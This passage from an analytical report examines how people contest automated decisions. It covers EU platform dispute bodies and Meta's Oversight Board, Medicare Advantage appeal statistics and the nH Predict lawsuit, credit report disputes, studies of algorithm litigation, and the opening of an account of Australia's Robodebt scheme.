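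After reviewing the content, the centre overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193. It issued another 7,378 default decisions in users' favour without such a review. Users therefore won 59 per cent of the disputes it reviewed, but 88 per cent of all the disputes it decided. The 85.5 per cent in the platforms' reports probably includes many default decisions too.

The type of dispute makes a great difference to whether anyone examines the content. The centre gives most of the numbers in this table as approximations, and the default decisions on accounts are what remains after subtracting the others:

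| What the user challenged | Decided after review | Platform overturned, as a share of those reviewed | Default decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A post that the platform left up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| A post that the platform removed | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| A suspended account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |

When a post is still online, the centre can follow the user's link and look at it without the platform's help. Once a platform has removed a post or suspended an account, usually only the platform can supply the evidence.

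We can't infer from these results how often platforms are wrong in general. Campaign groups supplied many of the disputes about posts left up, and they have an incentive to choose clear violations. The centre also benefits from a high success rate, which advertises its service. Platforms pay for the proceedings, and the centre's report invites readers to submit more disputes.

### Why a default decision may leave an account suspended

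Suppose Instagram suspends Lopes's bakery account after she publishes another post showing a knife. She takes the dispute to Appeals Centre Europe, which asks Meta for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Meta sends the centre her profile bio instead, which does not help it decide the case. After 30 days, the centre rules in her favour.

The ruling establishes only that Meta didn't send the post, not that the photo was acceptable. Meta doesn't have to carry it out, so Lopes's account may stay suspended even though she won. If she then goes to court, she'll have no reasoning from the ruling to rely on, whereas a decision on the content might have explained why a bread knife isn't a weapon for sale. Frustrated users write to the centre about such decisions every week.

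More than 5,000 disputes about suspended accounts were eligible, but the centre decided fewer than 150 of them based on the content. Facebook and Instagram accounted for more than 4,600 of the eligible disputes, and Meta sent the centre the content in fewer than 100 of those.

According to the centre, platforms sometimes reply that they can't find the content, even when the user has supplied all the details the platform agreed were necessary. Some platforms argue that suspensions for repeatedly sharing possibly violating content fall outside the Act's dispute process, which the centre considers wrong. YouTube sent nothing in the centre's first reporting period. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, an AFP report from October 2025, gives YouTube's explanation that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. YouTube began to send content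 after the two signed a data-sharing agreement, so the objection seems to have been at least partly genuine.

Technical problems are another plausible explanation. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, point out that some platforms can't easily trace a moderation decision through their own systems. RTR, an Austrian dispute body, reported that a complicated process for registering with platforms had hindered cooperation in about 44 per cent of its admissible cases. But Meta did send Appeals Centre Europe the content in about 500 disputes over removed posts, so it has a working way to share material, and its difficulty must be specific to suspended accounts.

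Platforms have one good argument against carrying out every default decision. When the centre could examine the content behind a suspension, it agreed with the platform about two-thirds of the time. If the other suspensions were similar, restoring every account would bring back many people who had broken the rules. The centre can't check whether they were similar, because the platforms didn't send it the content.

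### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

User Rights, a certified dispute body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each ruling and reports two measures of effectiveness for 2025. The first is the share of cases in which the platform ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended, including cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. The second is the share in which complainants got what they wanted, such as the return of a post or the removal of one they had reported.

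Suppose User Rights receives 100 disputes with a platform. The platform concedes 30 as soon as User Rights contacts it. User Rights sides with the platform in 20 of the others and with the complainant in 50, and the platform carries out 40 of those 50 rulings. The platform has then handled 90 cases as recommended (30 + 20 + 40), and 70 complainants have got what they wanted (30 + 40). Its implementation rate, the share of rulings in the complainant's favour that it carried out, is 80 per cent (40 out of 50).

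| Measure, 2025 | TikTok | LinkedIn | Meta's platforms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Platform handled the content as recommended | Nearly 90% | Not given | About 13% |
| Complainant got what they wanted | 69% | 53% | Under 7% |

If both measures cover the same disputes, fewer than seven in every 100 disputes with Meta ended with the complainant getting what they wanted, and User Rights agreed with Meta in about six more. In the other 87 or so, User Rights ruled for the complainant and Meta did not follow the recommendation. Even if all the successful complaints followed a ruling, Meta carried out only about 7 per cent of the rulings against it.

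Many of those rulings may have been default decisions. User Rights decided 66 per cent of the disputes over restricted content in which it expected material from the platform without enough information, nearly always for the complainant. Eder and colleagues don't separate these decisions by platform. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, and the rest work for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice to platforms. Both organisations benefit if platforms take dispute settlement more seriously, although it is hard to see how this interest would produce such a large difference between TikTok and Meta.

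Three civil society groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, took hate speech disputes to Appeals Centre Europe. The centre examined the posts in more than 1,000 of these disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 68 per cent. It knows of only "a handful" of these rulings that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or YouTube carried out. In the rest, the platforms rejected the ruling or didn't reply. Missing content can't explain this, since the centre had the posts. The platforms may disagree with the centre about what their own policies mean, and the Act allows them to. But a user who gets no reply can't tell whether anybody at the platform considered the ruling.

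Platforms do carry out some rulings. A Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude, which the photographer had blurred in line with Meta's rules, and the photo was back within about three months, available only to adults. TikTok confirmed that it had carried out a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. But it left up a video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say things they had not said, even after the centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy.

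Platforms may correct more decisions before a ruling than after one. At the start of a case, User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision immediately. These early reversals accounted for 35.8 per cent of completed cases in 2025, but the rate was more than half at one platform and around 2 per cent at another. An early reversal is quicker for the user and doesn't depend on a ruling that the platform can ignore.

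The out-of-court bodies have no power to restore content or accounts when they overturn a decision, although the Commission describes them as "restoring content and accounts". They also don't all collect the same information about what happens after they overturn a decision. Appeals Centre Europe still lacks consistent data from platforms on whether they implement its decisions, so an overall implementation rate isn't available.

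### Whether reversals change the software

Restoring Lopes's photo doesn't change the classifier that removed it, and her problem may be fairly common. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, which a knife photo might break, and overturned 65.

Eder and colleagues suggest that a platform could respond to such rulings by clarifying a policy it applies inconsistently, adjusting the threshold at which its software acts, or changing how it trains moderators. They don't give an example of a platform that made one of these changes in response to a ruling. Suppose the software removes any photo it scores above 0.80 as a weapon for sale, and pictures of bread knives tend to score 0.85. Staff who read 50 successful appeals from bakers and cookware shops would have good reason to add kitchen photos to the training data. Raising the threshold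 to 0.90 would also keep the bread knife photos up, but it might let through some real weapons that score 0.87.

The dispute bodies can't order such changes. Appeals Centre Europe decides individual disputes and doesn't comment on general policy in its decisions. Many disputes together can still reveal a pattern. digiQ, the Slovak group, submitted posts in Slovak that the platforms' software had mostly missed or that nobody had assessed, and the centre ruled against the platform in 84 per cent of the cases it reviewed. This suggests that the platforms moderate Slovak posts badly. With the groups' permission, the centre passed summaries of their disputes to the Commission and national regulators for a report on systemic risks. Regulators could follow up, but the summaries have not yet led to a change in any platform's software.

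Platforms also change their systems for reasons other than appeals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attribute a drop in mistaken enforcement to steps the company announced in January 2025 to allow more speech, including more targeted use of automated systems. Successful appeals may have helped Meta decide where to make these changes, but Meta doesn't trace the changes to appeals, so we can't count them as corrections.

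Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) report that the company is beginning to use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. Meta also cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 to 5,900, according to the newsletter writer Drecksler (2026). Better software could reduce wrongful removals. But the Act requires platforms to involve people in deciding complaints, so each complaint may get less attention if complaints don't fall along with staff numbers.

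### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds, can rule on individual posts and recommend policy changes. It selects a small number of disputes about Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta, according to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. In one 2026 case, it required Meta to remove an AI-generated video that bullied a young Muslim woman. The video was part of a viral series of similar posts, a wider problem that the Board can address by recommending changes to Meta's policies and enforcement. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but may refuse them.

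A case can succeed before the Board rules on it. If Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects a case, the Board issues a "summary" decision. Platforms also sometimes give way when User Rights contacts them. In both situations, the prospect of outside scrutiny leads to a correction that the ordinary process didn't produce.

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a report on its first five years, claims that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74 per cent of 317, but this also counts recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. Recommendations in these two groups have not led to corrections, so the share that changed something is probably well below three-quarters.

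Meta's own figures are more recent. By the end of 2025 it had responded to 326 recommendations, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, published by Meta. An appendix from Meta lists its progress on 89 of them during the second half of the year:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---:|
| Complete | 21 |
| In progress | 49 |
| Long term | 17 |
| No further updates | 2 |

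The 21 complete recommendations are 24 per cent of this list. That isn't the Board's overall success rate, because the list leaves out most of the 326 recommendations, presumably including many that Meta had already completed or refused.

Meta sometimes marks a recommendation "complete" without having done everything the Board asked. The Board wanted Meta's new research tool, the Content Library, to be as useful as CrowdTangle, the tool it replaced. The test was a representative survey in which at least 75 per cent of researchers, journalists and civil society groups believed they could reasonably continue their work with the new tool. Meta's update describes improvements and user feedback but gives no survey result. Meta classes the recommendation as partly implemented and complete, and promises no further updates.

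In another case, the Board asked Meta for figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta published them for EU countries, as EU law requires, and marked the recommendation complete. That change may be due more to the law than to the Board.

Other recommendations have led to system corrections that clearly affected many users. Following the Board's guidance, Meta made its notices more specific when it removes content after a government reports it as illegal. According to Turner's figures, the share of affected users who received a notice rose over one year by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. Users who know that a government asked for the removal can take their objection to the government as well as to Meta. The Board also credits its recommendations with Meta's decision to label content made or altered with AI.

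The Board has tried to measure such effects directly. After it ruled on an Iranian protest slogan in a 2022 case, Instagram posts containing the phrase "marg bar Khamenei" (literally "death to Khamenei") increased by 29 per cent. The figure appears in mr-branding's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), a blog post about the Board's five-year report. This is better evidence than a count of completed recommendations because it concerns what people could post. But protests in Iran could also have increased use of the phrase, so the ruling may not explain the whole rise.

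The Board has recently turned to suspended accounts, where the EU's dispute bodies have had the least success. Its first case on an account ban raised "serious questions" about due process at Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). The Board decides too few cases to give a review to each of the thousands of people with default decisions. But if it persuaded Meta to keep the post behind each suspension and show it to the user, users in Lopes's position would at least know what to dispute.

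## Records of appeals in health insurance and credit reporting

When an American health insurer reverses a refusal on appeal, it has agreed to cover the treatment, whereas an Instagram user can win a dispute and still find the account suspended. The best records of insurance appeals concern Medicare Advantage plans. These private plans now cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. They often require prior authorisation, which means the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient has it. Some insurers use AI to review the requests.

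### The denials that nobody tested

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). KFF is an American health policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. In round numbers:

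4,100,000 × 0.115 ≈ 470,000 denials appealed

470,000 × 0.807 ≈ 380,000 denials reversed

So insurers reversed about 9 per cent of their denials and upheld about 2 per cent. Nobody tested the other 3.6 million.

We can't apply the 80.7 per cent reversal rate to the denials that nobody appealed, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. But if only one in ten of those denials was wrong, that would be about 360,000 wrong denials, nearly as many as all the reversals.

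The trend since 2019 suggests that some winnable cases go unappealed. The appeal rate rose from 7.5 per cent in 2019 to 11.5 per cent in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed denials every year. If people had already been appealing nearly all the strong cases in 2019, the extra appeals should have been weaker and lowered the reversal rate. This is only weak evidence, because the mix of treatments may also have changed.

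The figures don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't show whether AI makes wrong denials more common or appeals more successful. A bill before Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act of 2025, would require insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of AI.

The other limit is that an appeal may succeed because of new documents, such as a scan that the doctor's office forgot to attach. That breaks the same-evidence assumption described earlier, so the 380,000 reversals aren't a minimum count of insurers' mistakes. A mistake by either the insurer or the doctor's office delays the patient's treatment.

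### Whether the 2025 figures show a change

Federal rules now require insurers to publish some of these rates. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first year of results from the largest insurers in three markets. The markets include Medicaid managed care, which is privately run public insurance for people on low incomes, and federal marketplace plans, which people buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov.

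| Market, 2025 | Standard requests denied | Appealed denials reversed | Automatic outside review if the insurer upholds a denial |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Federal marketplace plans | 18% | 43% | No |

The Medicare Advantage reversal rates of 80.7 per cent for 2024 and 67 per cent for 2025 cover different insurers and types of request, so the difference may not reflect a real fall. The 2024 figure comes from data that all Medicare Advantage insurers send to the government, and it includes urgent requests. The 2025 figure covers only standard requests to six insurers, which together have 69 per cent of enrolment.

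KFF also had to combine the figures for 2025 differently, weighting them by enrolment, because insurers must publish percentages but not the number of appeals behind them. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members. One reverses 90 per cent of 1,000 appealed denials and the other 40 per cent of 100. Together they reverse 940 of 1,100, or 85 per cent, but weighting by enrolment gives 65 per cent. Kaiser Permanente may have lowered the combined rate in this way. People appealed only 1.6 per cent of its denials in 2024, and it reversed 40 per cent of appealed denials in 2025, while Centene reversed more than 90 per cent. We therefore can't tell whether insurers became less willing to reverse their decisions.

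The three markets are also hard to compare. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to examine the first appeal closely. If so, Medicare Advantage's reversal rate may be high partly because its reviews are better, and the marketplace's rate may be lower because insurers there can uphold a bad denial with less risk.

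### Care after a hospital stay

HHS OIG has published more detailed figures on patients who need further care when they leave hospital. Its data for June 2024 come from 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage enrolment, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026). The figures on skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, are in HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). A companion report covers rehabilitation hospitals and long-term care hospitals, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings the two together. The last column here multiplies the appeal rate by the reversal rate:

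| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Reversal rates on appeal range from 36 to 95 per cent, but at least 83 per cent of denials stood for each type of care. Out of 10,000 requests for a nursing facility, insurers denied about 1,200. Patients and doctors appealed 216 of these denials and won about 205. They did not appeal the other 984.

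HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care. KFF offers another possible reason for the 95 per cent. If an insurer upholds a denial and the independent reviewer disagrees, the insurer's public star rating can suffer. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to grant almost all of them.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same insurers face the same outside review when they deny stays in long-term care hospitals, and there they reversed only 36 per cent. Money may account for some of the difference. In government-run traditional Medicare, an average stay in 2023 cost $43,000 in a long-term care hospital and $16,000 in a nursing facility, so an insurer has more reason to defend denials of hospital stays. Or the nursing facility denials may have been much weaker. An outside reviewer could settle this by rereading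 a random sample of denials that nobody appealed.

HHS OIG also found that insurers denied 40 per cent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. No resident could have seen this pattern from their own denial alone. HHS OIG asked the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, to investigate the difference and regularly collect data on individual requests. CMS did not clearly say whether it agreed. The page for the companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, still lists its recommendations as unimplemented, with an update due on 7 December 2026.

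### Why so few people appeal

The insurers' data don't include people's reasons for giving up, so the explanations are partly guesswork. The most obvious explanation is the effort involved. KFF describes the appeals process as potentially complicated and time-consuming for patients and doctors. In its earlier research, a quarter of insured adults had trouble understanding terms their insurer used.

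Time is especially short for patients waiting in a hospital bed. An initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many Medicare Advantage members pay a daily charge while they wait. Rather than wait, families may accept a cheaper kind of care, take the patient home or pay for a nursing facility themselves. AI-drafted appeals could reduce the paperwork but wouldn't shorten the insurer's review.

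People also seem to appeal more when more is at stake. The appeal rate rises from 18 per cent for nursing facilities to 31 per cent for rehabilitation hospitals and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, and the cost of a stay rises in the same order. Patients in long-term care hospitals are also sicker, and the hospitals that would admit them have the staff and a financial reason to help them appeal.

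Appeal rates also vary by insurer. In 2024 the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6 per cent at Kaiser to 19.9 per cent at CVS Health, a gap that probably isn't explained by members' determination alone. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle disagreements informally or may be reluctant to challenge Kaiser. Finally, some patients don't appeal because the denial was right, or because the insurer approved something nearly as good. In 2024, 27 per cent of denials were partial, as when an insurer approves 10 therapy sessions after the doctor asked for 14.

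### The nH Predict lawsuit

naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, processed half of the nursing facility requests that HHS OIG examined. It denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9 per cent for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. naviHealth also built nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others.

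In *Plaintiffs’ Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients accused UnitedHealth of using AI "in place of real medical professionals" to wrongfully deny care. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026) by Potter, a prominent critic of the industry. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) confirms that appeals were made for Lokken and that the insurer didn't cover the care he received after the denial.

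The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90 per cent error rate" comes from the lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. If that means 20 appeals for every 10,000 denials, then 18 succeeded and 9,980 denials were not appealed. Estimating the algorithm's error rate would require evidence about those 9,980. The 0.2 per cent also looks low beside HHS OIG's 18 per cent, perhaps because the plaintiffs' figure counts all patients, not just those who were denied coverage.

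HHS OIG's 97 per cent doesn't measure nH Predict's error rate either. The figure covers requests to enter a nursing facility, whereas Lokken's coverage ended after treatment had begun. HHS OIG also did not record which denials relied on the algorithm.

UnitedHealth denies the allegations. It describes nH Predict as a guide to the care a patient may need, and in court it called the claim that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise". But Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If this reading of the documents is right, staff could formally make every decision and still have almost no freedom to disagree with the software.

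UnitedHealth has also argued that the patients had not completed their appeals. Courts often require people to finish an agency's own appeals process before they sue, a rule called exhaustion. The rule usually makes sense because the agency may correct the mistake more cheaply than a court, but here it could leave almost no one both willing and able to sue. Patients who win an early appeal get their care and have little reason to sue, while those who give up because they are ill or out of money have not finished the process. Only someone who lost at every stage would clearly be free to challenge the algorithm, and that person may have the weakest case.

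The exhaustion argument hasn't stopped the lawsuit so far, though it was still among the 23 defences in UnitedHealth's answer of March 2025, according to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that nH Predict made the decisions, but not that it was inaccurate.

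That distinction shaped what UnitedHealth had to disclose. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, required documents on how nH Predict works, its goals, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth also had to hand over its expected savings on post-hospital care, reviews by its internal AI board, and records of how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend such care. Some of the material goes back to 2017, two years before the company adopted the tool, so the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after. A Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care more than doubled after the tool was adopted, though other things may have changed at the same time.

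But the court let UnitedHealth withhold the algorithm's source code, rules and data, and the medical guidelines behind it, because they aren't relevant to the claim that the company broke a promise about who makes coverage decisions. The plaintiffs may learn a lot about how managers used nH Predict and still be unable to run Lokken's case through it again.

UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that the court let the company add a new defence on 1 September. The plaintiffs want compensation partly for overpaying for their insurance, and UnitedHealth replies that a court may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs' deadline for naming expert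 witnesses moved to 14 October. When UnitedHealth filed its new answer on 4 September, almost three years after the first complaint, the court had not ruled on whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients or whether the company did anything wrong.

### How a credit report dispute works

Disputes about credit reports should be simpler than health insurance appeals, because the person is asking for a change to a record, not a new judgement. Suppose a bank refuses Anna Brandt a car loan because her credit report lists a card debt that belongs to another Anna Brandt. The report comes from one of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which collect records from lenders every month.

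Brandt tells the bureau that the debt isn't hers and attaches a letter from the card company. The bureau's staff or software reduces her complaint to a standard code, such as the one for "not his or hers", sometimes with a short note. The bureau sends the code to the card company on an electronic form through e-OSCAR, a network the bureaus set up for this purpose. The card company compares the form with its own records and replies that the debt is correct, needs changing or should be deleted. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the bureau normally has 30 days to finish, and up to 45 in some cases.

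If the card company doesn't reply in time or can't verify the debt, the bureau must delete or correct it. This gives Brandt one advantage over the Instagram users described earlier, because when a platform doesn't reply, the result is a ruling that the platform can ignore.

If the mistake is in the card company's own database, checking the form against that database will confirm it, much as rerunning Kerr's application with the wrong pay would produce another refusal. Brandt's letter could reveal the mistake, but only if someone reads it. In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, reported that the credit bureaus passed about 85 per cent of disputed items to lenders and generally didn't forward the documents people had mailed. The following year, the bureaus added a way to send documents through e-OSCAR.

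A successful dispute only corrects the report that future lenders will see. The bank doesn't have to reconsider the car loan, so Brandt has to apply again.

### How often credit disputes succeed, and whether errors return

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces credit reporting law, ran a study that avoided the main problem with the insurance figures by recruiting consumers rather than waiting for them to complain. It helped 1,001 people check their reports from all three bureaus and encouraged those who found a possible error to dispute it. About a quarter found an error that might matter to a lender. Roughly four in five of those who filed a dispute had their report changed in some way, or about one in five of everyone in the study.

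Most of the changes had modest effects. About 13 per cent of participants saw a credit score change, and about 5 per cent moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. The sample was imperfect because people had to agree to take part, but it included people who would never have looked at their reports on their own. A similar study of Medicare Advantage could show how many of the 3.6 million unappealed denials would have been upheld.

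In 2015, the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved. Of these, 84 still believed their reports contained a mistake, and half of them planned to give up on the dispute. The other 37 now accepted the disputed information as correct, so an unsuccessful dispute doesn't always mean the process failed.

The three bureaus reported giving relief far less often for complaints sent through the CFPB, in fewer than 2 per cent of those the regulator examined for 2021, down from nearly 25 per cent in 2019. People often complained to the CFPB after an ordinary dispute had failed, so these were probably harder cases than those in the FTC's study. The bureaus also suspected that credit repair companies had written many of the complaints, and often declined to answer those in substance. The fall over two years seems too steep to reflect a change in the quality of complaints,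 and more likely reflects a change in how the bureaus handled them.

Corrected errors can also come back. Lenders send bureaus new data every month, so if the bureau deletes Brandt's false debt but the card company doesn't correct its own records, the next month's data will include it. The bureau can block the debt, but the block may fail if the card company sells the debt to a collector, who reports it under a new account number. The law allows a bureau to restore a deleted item only if the lender certifies that it is accurate, and the bureau must then notify the consumer within five business days.

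The FTC's follow-up found that deleted items had returned for very few participants. But in January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to pay $15 million after finding, among other faults, that it had ignored documents people sent and let deleted errors back into their reports. Equifax was handling about 765,000 disputes a month, so even a rare fault could affect thousands of people. Brandt is safest if the card company corrects its own database and sends the correction to all three bureaus, because a deletion at one bureau doesn't fix the source of the error.

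## Court disputes and failures in public programmes

A public agency can reverse its decision for everyone who appeals and keep using the same faulty method for everyone else. People have turned to courts, newspapers and parliaments to change the method itself, and two 2026 papers collect such disputes.

### Evidence and success in 168 disputes

*Beyond Explanation*, which sorts failed objections into the five types described earlier, also lists 168 legal disputes over algorithms between 2012 and 2025. They concern jobs, housing, healthcare, policing, public benefits, credit and online platforms, mostly in the United States. Stewart recorded how much evidence the objectors obtained in each dispute and how it ended. Full access meant the objectors had the data about them, the system's outputs, and either its logic or comparable cases. Partial access meant they had outputs or could see a pattern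 in aggregate figures, but lacked the inputs or the logic.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still going on |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the disputes that had ended, people with some access succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. In that one case, California's unemployment agency reversed mass lockouts of claimants after a public outcry and pressure from legislators. Explanations seemed to make little difference. People failed in all four disputes where the organisation gave a detailed explanation but no evidence, and people who had evidence did about equally well with or without a good explanation.

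These figures don't prove that evidence makes people win, and Stewart doesn't claim that they do. Lawyers may turn away clients who have no evidence, or drop a case when the documents favour the other side. A strong case may also persuade a judge to order the defendant to hand over documents, so its strength would explain both the access and the win. Some people may have lost for the same reason that they got no evidence. Three of the failures without access concern Uber or Lyft drivers, and the list mentions arbitration in each. Arbitration is a private process that a contract can require instead of a lawsuit, and a driver bound by such a contract gets neither the company's documents nor a judgment.

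Stewart coded every case alone, then recoded 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same answer on access in 47 and on outcome in 48. The coding was stable, but another researcher might have disagreed with it. The rule for borderline cases is a particular problem. Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Plaintiffs with specific claims are more likely to win anyway, so the rule itself creates some of the measured link between access and winning.

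The group without access is also small and inconsistently reported. The main table has 11 such disputes that had ended, but two later tables have 13. The paper uses disputes with Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as examples in which evidence wasn't enough, yet its case list records all three as having no access. The classification of the six failures with full access is also doubtful. They are lawsuits against online platforms, and Stewart attributes their failure to Section 230, an American law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. But courts dismissed these lawsuits before the two sides would normally exchange evidence, so it is hard to see how the plaintiffs had full access.

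A dispute counts as a success if it ended in a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment for the plaintiff, a court order or a formal finding by a regulator. Only some of these outcomes require a change to the system, so a dispute would count even if the company paid one person $90,000 and kept using the same software. The 93 per cent success rate for people with evidence therefore measures favourable legal outcomes, and the rate of system corrections could be much lower.

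### How institutions respond, and when they change a system

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, by Yulu Pi and colleagues, follows fewer disputes, 43, but in more detail. The researchers selected varied cases from 87 candidates and stopped when further cases added nothing new. We therefore can't use the sample to estimate how often objectors succeed, but it helps distinguish the things they can achieve.

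| Level of outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Someone gets compensation, or gets back what they lost | Air Canada compensated a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares |
| System | The institution repairs or withdraws the AI system | Stanford's hospitals dropped an algorithm that left frontline doctors out of the first Covid vaccinations |
| Structural | Laws, policies or practices change beyond one system | Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the legal basis for a police data platform |
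| Minimal or unresolved | Little or nothing changes | Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has largely avoided paying European fines |

A system or the structure around it can change before any individual gets a remedy. Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted minors' use of its chats before any of the lawsuits over harm to teenagers had ended.

Pi and colleagues identify six ways institutions respond. An institution may deny responsibility, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. It may also deny or play down the harm. When a scoring tool that Arkansas introduced in 2016 sharply cut home care for nearly half of the people receiving it through Medicaid, officials pointed to the people whose hours had gone up. Arkansas also tried to restrict where people could object, by arguing that they had to finish the agency's own appeals before going to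 court. The Arkansas Supreme Court rejected that argument, which UnitedHealth has also used in the nH Predict lawsuit.

Other institutions defend the algorithm as better than human judgement, or keep it secret. When Houston teachers challenged an algorithm that rated their work, the school district replied that the formula was proprietary. Others concede slowly or in part. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting changes to the algorithm. This can satisfy the people most likely to sue but leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

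Institutions more readily repaired or withdrew a system when the harm was concrete and clearly due to their own decision, when objectors formed coalitions and attracted publicity, and when a cheap alternative was available. Four of the disputes with these features, including the Stanford dispute and the one over English A-level grades, ended within a year. In São Paulo, by contrast, the authorities had already paid for facial recognition in the metro, and they argued to its opponents that abandoning it would cost more than keeping it. After objectors win a ruling or a promise, the main difficulty is getting the institution to carry it out.

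These conditions are plausible, but Pi and colleagues derived them from the same 43 disputes that the conditions are meant to explain. The order of events is easier to follow in the four public programmes below.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services took a person's earnings from tax records, often annual totals, and spread them evenly over the fortnights they covered, a calculation simple enough to do by hand. But benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. If the average didn't match the earnings the person had reported, the department asked them to explain the difference, and if they couldn't, it could raise a debt against them.

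Nina Doyle, an invented student, has no job for half the year and receives A$500 a fortnight. For the other half she earns A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 in a fortnight. Doyle has received exactly what she was due. But her earnings for the year are A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, and a person who earned that much while claiming would be entitled to only

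500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100.

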